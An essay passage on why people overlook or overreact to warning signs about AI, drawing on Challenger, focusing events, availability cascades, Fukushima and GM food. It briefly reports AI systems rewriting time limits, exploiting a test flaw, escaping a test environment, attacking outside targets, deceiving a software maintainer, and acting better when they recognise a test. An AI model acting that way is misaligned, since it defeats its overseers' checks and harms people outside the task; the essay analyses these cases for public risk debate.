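### Getting used to strange behaviour

People can also notice a sign and then decide that it no longer counts. Scott Alexander describes this in his September 2024 blog post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. Around 2010, he writes, people could easily have said that a dangerous AI would lie to its users, do things its makers did not want, edit its own code, or try to hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done some version of all of these, and hardly anyone was frightened, because each case had a dull explanation.

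The title refers to two examples. The Japanese company Sakana built a program that carried out research and wrote papers. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the program sometimes rewrote the code to extend the limit. Strawberry was the codename of OpenAI's o1 model. During a hacking test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model got the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test's setup. Both programs were pursuing the tasks they had been given, and nobody was harmed.

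The same thing has happened with signs of ability. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go and the creation of art as signs that human-level AI was close. AI then did all three, but there was still no general agreement that human-level AI was close.

Sometimes people have good reason to change their standards. Yudkowsky argues that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. It would have been a mistake to keep treating chess as a sign of human-level AI just because someone had once said it would be. Similarly, people who worried in 2010 about an AI that lies were probably imagining one that schemes, and a chatbot that invents a reference is much less sinister.

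People might miss real signs of danger if they explain away each incident separately and never consider them together. Suppose there have been five incidents, and each has an 80% chance of having an innocent explanation. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all five incidents are innocent is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one is probably a real sign. If a single explanation, such as careless testing, covers all five, the chance that all are innocent stays at 80%. To judge a series of incidents, people need to know whether the innocent explanations share a common cause.

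The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process at NASA. After the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage. They investigated, decided the margin of safety was large enough, and kept flying. The damage recurred, and each time they accepted a little more of it as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

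In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the space shuttle launch had mostly followed the rules, although many people blamed them for knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, the organisation had gradually come to accept more risk, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. People in the near-miss experiments similarly took a lucky escape as proof of safety, but in this case a whole organisation wrote that reassurance into its procedures.

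The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers warned that the cold might harm its seals. The discussion focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern much clearer. Seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the nineteen warmer ones.

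AI developers could make the same mistake if they publish striking incidents without saying how many tests had no problems. Ten escapes in a hundred tests would be far more worrying than ten in a million. Vaughan's account has a weakness as a guide to AI, however, because she began with a disaster and looked back for its causes, and many organisations tolerate small faults for decades without a disaster. NASA's engineers could also compare the damage with a written design, but nobody has an agreed description of how a capable AI system normally behaves.

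### Harm that is absent or hard to see

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model. The model acted deceptively and maliciously towards a real software project and its maintainer, both outside the test. The institute published its investigation in October and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

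Coxon's resignation made international news, and he soon gave interviews on CNN and PBS. The July incident seems to have attracted far less attention, although only a count of articles about each could confirm this. Yet the incident was new evidence of how an AI system behaves, while the resignation was mainly evidence of what people inside the companies believed. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior researcher's departure drew so much attention, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the same danger in 2014.

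A resignation suits the news better than a technical report. Coxon could sit in a studio and say that everyone might die, while the institute's report covered something that had happened three months earlier and hurt nobody. But AI incidents sometimes make the news without causing serious harm. Journalists widely described the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July as having "gone rogue", although the attack did little economic damage. In that case, many technology reporters already knew the target's name.

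Journalists can also report an event fully and still put it in the wrong category. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers treated Mythos as a story about hackers misusing a tool, when they should have asked whether people could control it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version escaped a closed test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. The incident was easy to overlook next to thousands of software flaws.

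People disagree about how worrying these incidents are. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, because its engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. The British test also ran with safeguards off and with internet access, so it is a poor guide to what customers will experience, but a better guide to what a model might do if its safeguards failed. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

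The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 caused real harm that is difficult to see. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the new breaches probably involved AI, but investigators often have to infer this, and some of the increase could come from companies reporting more. As with radon, the damage is spread over many victims who may never learn the cause, and journalists have no single event to cover.

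On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. These statements do not seem to have alarmed the public the way the resignation did. This may be partly because "not novel" sounds reassuring, even though an ordinary attack can do more damage than an ingenious one if it becomes cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

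### Would a serious accident wake people up?

Some people who expect the public to ignore small signs hope that a serious but survivable accident would change its mind. Political scientists call a disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. The public and politicians must also learn of it at about the same time. He included the word "potential" because many such events change little.

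Birkland compared how American politicians responded to oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Oil spills provide the best support for the hope that a disaster will prompt lawmakers to act. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also required new tankers to have double hulls.

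Hurricanes did enormous damage but led to less policy change than earthquakes. Birkland argues that this is because scientists and engineers were ready to use an earthquake to promote reform, while few organised groups were ready to use a hurricane that way. Nuclear power had organised groups on both sides, and after Three Mile Island each used the accident to argue for the position it already held.

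The size of a disaster does not determine the response. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. The government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the one it passed in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill.

AI resembles nuclear power more than hurricanes in that campaigners, companies and politicians already hold opposing positions on it. If criminals used an AI system to black out a city, some people would demand limits on AI and others would demand better protection for power stations. Both could be right, but a law written after such an attack might do nothing about systems that escape their makers' control. Birkland found that people had already proposed most of the measures politicians debated after the attacks of 11 September 2001.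 A disaster therefore tends to help whoever already has a plan, whether or not the plan is good.

The rise in cyberattacks barely fits Birkland's definition, since it built up over months and hit many unconnected victims. The attack on Hugging Face fits better, and Dario Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But he was already worried about AI, so his reaction doesn't show that such an attack would persuade people who weren't. Birkland's cases also come from one country and from hazards that leave survivors to hold hearings, which an AI catastrophe might not do.

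### Agreeing on the signs in advance

Grace observes that fire alarms are man-made. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and how people should respond. People could do the same for AI by agreeing which signs would lead to which response, much as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended for epidemics. This would help with several of the problems above, because people who act on a rule do not look frightened, and a written standard is harder to relax without anyone noticing. Grace adds that people can write a cautious rule long before an emergency without seeming afraid.

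Companies have already adopted versions of this idea. Sixteen of them promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. A year later Anthropic tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Its rules covered that situation, so it could act before establishing whether the model had this ability.

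Safety checks on AI models depend on somebody's judgement. A company that assesses its own model has a financial reason to find it just below the safety limit, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible for one company, but if every company did the same, they could all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful.

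Choosing which signs should trigger a response is also difficult. If people in 2010 had agreed to halt AI research as soon as a program tried to get round a test, o1's behaviour in 2024 might have triggered a halt over a badly configured computer. A few false alarms like that could discredit the agreement. It would be better to match the response to the strength of the sign, so that a minor incident leads to an outside investigation and only much stronger evidence stops development. Even a well-chosen list would omit dangers that nobody had imagined, and people might take the absence of alarms as proof of safety.

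People may also disregard early warnings and respond only to the last one. The United Nations and aid agencies have formal criteria for famine, including the child malnutrition rate and the daily death rate. Forecasters began warning of a crisis in Somalia in late 2010, but much of the aid arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died, perhaps half of them before the declaration.

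## When has alarm outrun the evidence, and could it with AI?

People died in Somalia because aid came late, but overreacting to a danger can also cause deaths. The best-studied cases began with a real problem, such as a leaking waste dump or a damaged reactor, so the dispute is about how large a response was reasonable.

### How a belief feeds on itself

In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic and adds two reasons why people repeat what others say.

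People who know little about a danger reasonably treat their neighbours' worry as evidence, which produces an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, doubters keep quiet or exaggerate their alarm because they don't want to seem stupid or callous. Suppose Ann and Bob say a waste dump is dangerous, and Carl privately doubts it but agrees aloud. Dana hears three people agree and becomes sincerely worried, but she might not have worried if Carl had been honest. Each expression of alarm also makes the danger easier to call to mind, and the remaining doubters meet fewer people who agree with them.

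How worried Dana should be depends on how many of Ann, Bob and Carl looked into the matter themselves, which she usually can't tell. Suppose she starts with even odds, and anyone who investigates gets the right answer 70% of the time. Their agreement should raise her estimate to about 93% (0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³)) if all three investigated separately, but only to 70% if Bob and Carl repeated what Ann said.

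Campaigners, companies and officials sometimes start a cascade on purpose, though Kuran and Sunstein think many of them believe what they say. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The group planned its publicity so that people would hear the message repeatedly from different outlets. Many schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000.

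### The dump at Love Canal

Their longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the school board for $1. Builders put up a school and more than 200 houses. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976.

In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived near the dump, read frightening stories about it in the local newspaper and began knocking on doors. Tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements, but federal officials said the water was safe to drink. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs demanded to know how the dump would affect everyone else. Within weeks the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

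People who questioned the evidence of harm now risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 newspapers reported a leaked study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no control group, so nobody could tell whether 11 was unusually high. Residents then took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. In December Congress created the Superfund, a national programme for cleaning up toxic waste. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme.

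Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the dump was ever a significant risk to anyone. They thought the money would have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on improving diets and discouraging smoking.

Later health studies partly support them. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,052 people and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, about 5% fewer than expected from rates elsewhere in New York State. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above the expected number, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the excess. The same team's *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008) found no difference in overall death rates.

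Other findings suggest the dump did some harm. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, found significantly more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation. They also cite tests of stored blood that found higher levels of two chemicals in people who had lived closest to the canal. In *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, the campaign group Gibbs founded, accuses the state of failing to assess the harm properly. It treats the extra bladder and kidney cancers as established, with more certainty than the numbers justify.

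The national clean-up is easier to defend than the most extreme claims about Love Canal. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, compared births within two kilometres of a toxic site with births slightly further away, before and after the clean-up. Living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Walker Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, argue that publicity campaigns do more good than harm, because Congress rarely acts without public pressure. They also reject the comparison with smoking, because smokers have some control over their habit, while families near a dump may not know it is there.

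Love Canal therefore seems to have been a real danger that many people greatly overestimated. Kuran and Sunstein say, fairly, that their argument doesn't depend on the examples they chose, but then it needs other evidence. Their account of Love Canal shows that doubters faced abuse, but not how many residents or officials privately doubted the danger, and a reputational cascade requires people to hide their doubts. They also point out that the same process can hide a serious danger if worried people keep quiet for fear of looking like fanatics.

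### More driving after 11 September

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,595 of them died on the roads over the next year as a result. That is six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

Gigerenzer had no record of who drove instead of flying, so he looked for indirect signs of a switch. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. Driving increased, at first most sharply on the rural interstate highways that people use for long journeys.

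| Increase in miles driven, compared with a year earlier | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

He then compared fatal crashes with the average for the previous five years, adjusted slightly for the trend earlier in 2001. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected in the twelve months from October 2001, and each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average.

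Gigerenzer acknowledges that such a comparison cannot rule out other causes, and his own figures give a reason for caution. Excess crashes averaged about 106 a month in late 2001, when long-distance driving had risen most, and 132 a month in the first nine months of 2002, when the rise was smaller. But deaths increased most in the regions where driving had increased most, which fits his explanation. New airport queues may also have put people off flying, so fear may not account for every extra car journey.

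Avoiding planes after the 11 September attacks was probably an over-reaction, even given what people knew at the time. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if attacks on that scale had happened about once a month. How people reacted also depended on their alternatives. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise.

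### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. All the country's other reactors shut down within 14 months, and power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) traced how the shutdowns affected deaths through the price of electricity.

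Electricity prices rose by up to 38% in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power and much less elsewhere. Because regulators approved the increases at different times in different regions, the researchers could compare places that faced the same winter but different prices. When electricity cost more, households used less of it, especially in winter, and more people died in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths.

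This extrapolation is the main uncertainty, because people in smaller towns may heat their homes differently. Whether the shutdown killed more people than the accident also depends on it. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. The total slightly exceeds the deaths in the 21 cities but is less than a third of the national figure.

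Even that comparison is a little off, since the closures were meant to prevent another accident and could not undo the first. If the national figure is right, they saved lives overall only if they prevented more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, and Japan had suffered one in about four decades of nuclear power. But a worse accident was possible. In March 2011 Japanese officials drew up a worst case in which people might have to leave Tokyo. A count of deaths also omits the loss of homes and farmland. Stopping reactors for inspection after such an accident was sensible, but the case for keeping all of them closed for years is much weaker.

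Germany faced no tsunami, but it closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used a machine-learning model trained on power station records to predict how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired stations and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The 2020 version put those deaths at about 1,100 a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

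The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Doctors cannot identify the individual victims of air pollution, so the researchers had to multiply the extra pollution by an estimated effect on death rates, then put a price on each death. Their model covered only the demand left after wind and solar power, so it would miss any extra wind and solar power that the phase-out encouraged. Even so, they conclude that a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

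Fukushima was only one reason for the German decision. Protests against nuclear power had begun in the 1970s, and an earlier government had already planned to close every reactor. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Some of them may have known its drawbacks and wanted to avoid nuclear waste anyway, but Jarvis and colleagues suspect that deaths from coal smoke were less noticeable than a reactor accident.

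### Genetically modified food in Europe

In 1996 British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. It cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. That year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American companies also began shipping GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Early in 1999 newspapers were running stories about "Frankenstein food".

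In *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, Lynn Frewer, Susan Miles and Roy Marsh (2002) reported surveys in which fear of GM food faded after media coverage peaked, but its perceived benefits did not show a matching recovery. Trust in the regulators hardly changed. The surveys could not separate the effect of coverage from that of other events at the time. Perceived benefit matters separately from perceived risk because someone who sees no benefit in a product has no reason to accept even a tiny risk. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers to control weeds and insects, so shoppers who saw little benefit to themselves were not being foolish.

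Governments acted while concern was high. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and they stayed in force after the moratorium ended. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so that year. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, more than 25 years after the newspaper headlines.

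Evidence that GM crops were harmful never emerged. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research by more than 500 groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about health in 2016. The restrictions also had harmful effects. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of delays to Golden Rice, which contains extra vitamin A. That figure assumes the rice was otherwise ready to grow, which critics dispute.

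Many people's objections to GM crops had never been only about safety. For the project *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues (2001) ran 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit from them and who had decided to introduce them. They disliked the power of a few large companies and expected officials to hide mistakes, as they had with beef during the BSE crisis. European policy fits this account better than one based on simple fear, since the EU kept importing millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed.

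In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) make a similar point against Sunstein, who wanted exaggerated public fears handled by experts shielded from politics. They argue that people's attitudes to a risk often express how they think society should work. But if Europeans mainly objected to corporate control, food safety law was a poor remedy. A multinational can get through a long, expensive approval process more easily than a university laboratory can, so the rules may have strengthened the companies people distrusted.

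### What an over-reaction to AI would look like

The alarm of September 2026 had some features of a cascade, since the heads of rival companies endorsed a slowdown within hours of one another. But unlike Dana, who knew nothing about the dump, each could see his own company's test results. Their agreement was therefore stronger evidence than repetition, though weaker than agreement among people with no shared culture or interests. Quinnipiac's polls showed no rise in public pessimism about daily life, so there is little sign of a mass cascade. A cascade could also play down the danger, if Republican officials who were worried kept silent after the president called it a hoax. Researchers could look for both kinds by comparing what people say anonymously with what they say in public.

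Some people think AI policy is already an over-reaction, or soon will be. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. Others without that financial interest are also sceptical of drastic measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse and accidents. Their case relies partly on AI spreading slowly through the economy, which is less certain now than when they wrote.

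Delaying AI would mean losing some of its benefits. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled when to allow self-driving cars on American roads. In most scenarios, allowing them once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. But a law aimed at preventing AI takeover need not delay specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so the benefits lost through caution depend heavily on which systems the law covers.

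Measuring such losses is difficult even when a restriction is sudden. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two days, then recovered as many got around the block. In a later analysis of more programmers, they found that experienced ones did less of their routine work, while the output of less experienced ones briefly improved.

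Rules can also target the wrong systems. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill could give people a false sense of security. Supporters replied that new dangers were most likely to appear first in the largest models. Both points have merit, but any threshold based on cost becomes outdated as training gets cheaper.

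Strict rules could also drive development to another country, as they helped drive BASF's research out of Germany. If the new host were less careful, the original country would lose the benefits of AI and still face the danger. This objection applies more to one country acting alone than to an international agreement, which is why Amodei wanted governments to seek one. Companies may also accept strict rules to keep access to a rich market. In November 2026, federal over-reaction in the United States was still mostly a prediction, since Trump opposed robust regulation.

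### Is delay cheap?

People who favour slowing down reply that a delay does little harm compared with an irreversible loss. The cost-loss rule clarifies the disagreement by weighing the harm a precaution does against the harm it would avoid. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. A one-year delay would then mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points.

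| If AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify one year's delay | Needed to justify ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of deaths | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| Nearly all deaths | 0.7 points | 7 points |

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people alive today, who will all die without a great advance in medicine. On that basis, he found it was often worth accepting even a high risk of catastrophe, though a short pause just before full deployment could still make sense. Much of the dispute is therefore about whose lives count and how much AI could do for them.

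The reply also assumes that delay makes AI safer. A year's delay could easily cut the risk by more than 0.07 points if researchers learn to control AI systems in that time, but it could increase the risk if careful companies stop and careless ones catch up. Nobody has measured either effect.

Delays can also last much longer than planned. The European moratorium was supposed to last until the new rules were ready, but many of the restrictions remained for decades. American approvals of new reactors also stalled for decades after Three Mile Island. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce this danger, but it could expire when people needed it.

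### Voting against data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes could reflect fear of AI, since people who cannot vote on a new model can vote against a data centre. They could also simply reflect local objections to a large development nearby.

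Opponents of data centers talked mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). They were objecting long before September. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

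The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills has a solid basis in some places. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it. The complaint about water is weaker nationally. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 48 million gallons a day in 2023, while the country withdraws over 300 billion gallons a day. A single large site can still strain a dry town's supply.

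These figures make the separate-grievances explanation more likely, but fear of AI could still contribute. Someone who already dislikes AI may be quicker to believe that a data centre will drain the local river. The results also come from places where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they are weak evidence about voters elsewhere. To separate the motives, pollsters could describe the same building to different residents as a data centre for AI, a data centre for storing bank records, or a factory that uses as much power and water. If residents opposed the AI version much more strongly than the others, fear or dislike of AI would be part of the reason.

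Whether the votes were an over-reaction depends partly on the motive. Rejecting a data centre may protect a town's water supply, but it almost certainly won't prevent an AI catastrophe, because the company can build somewhere else and train the same model there.
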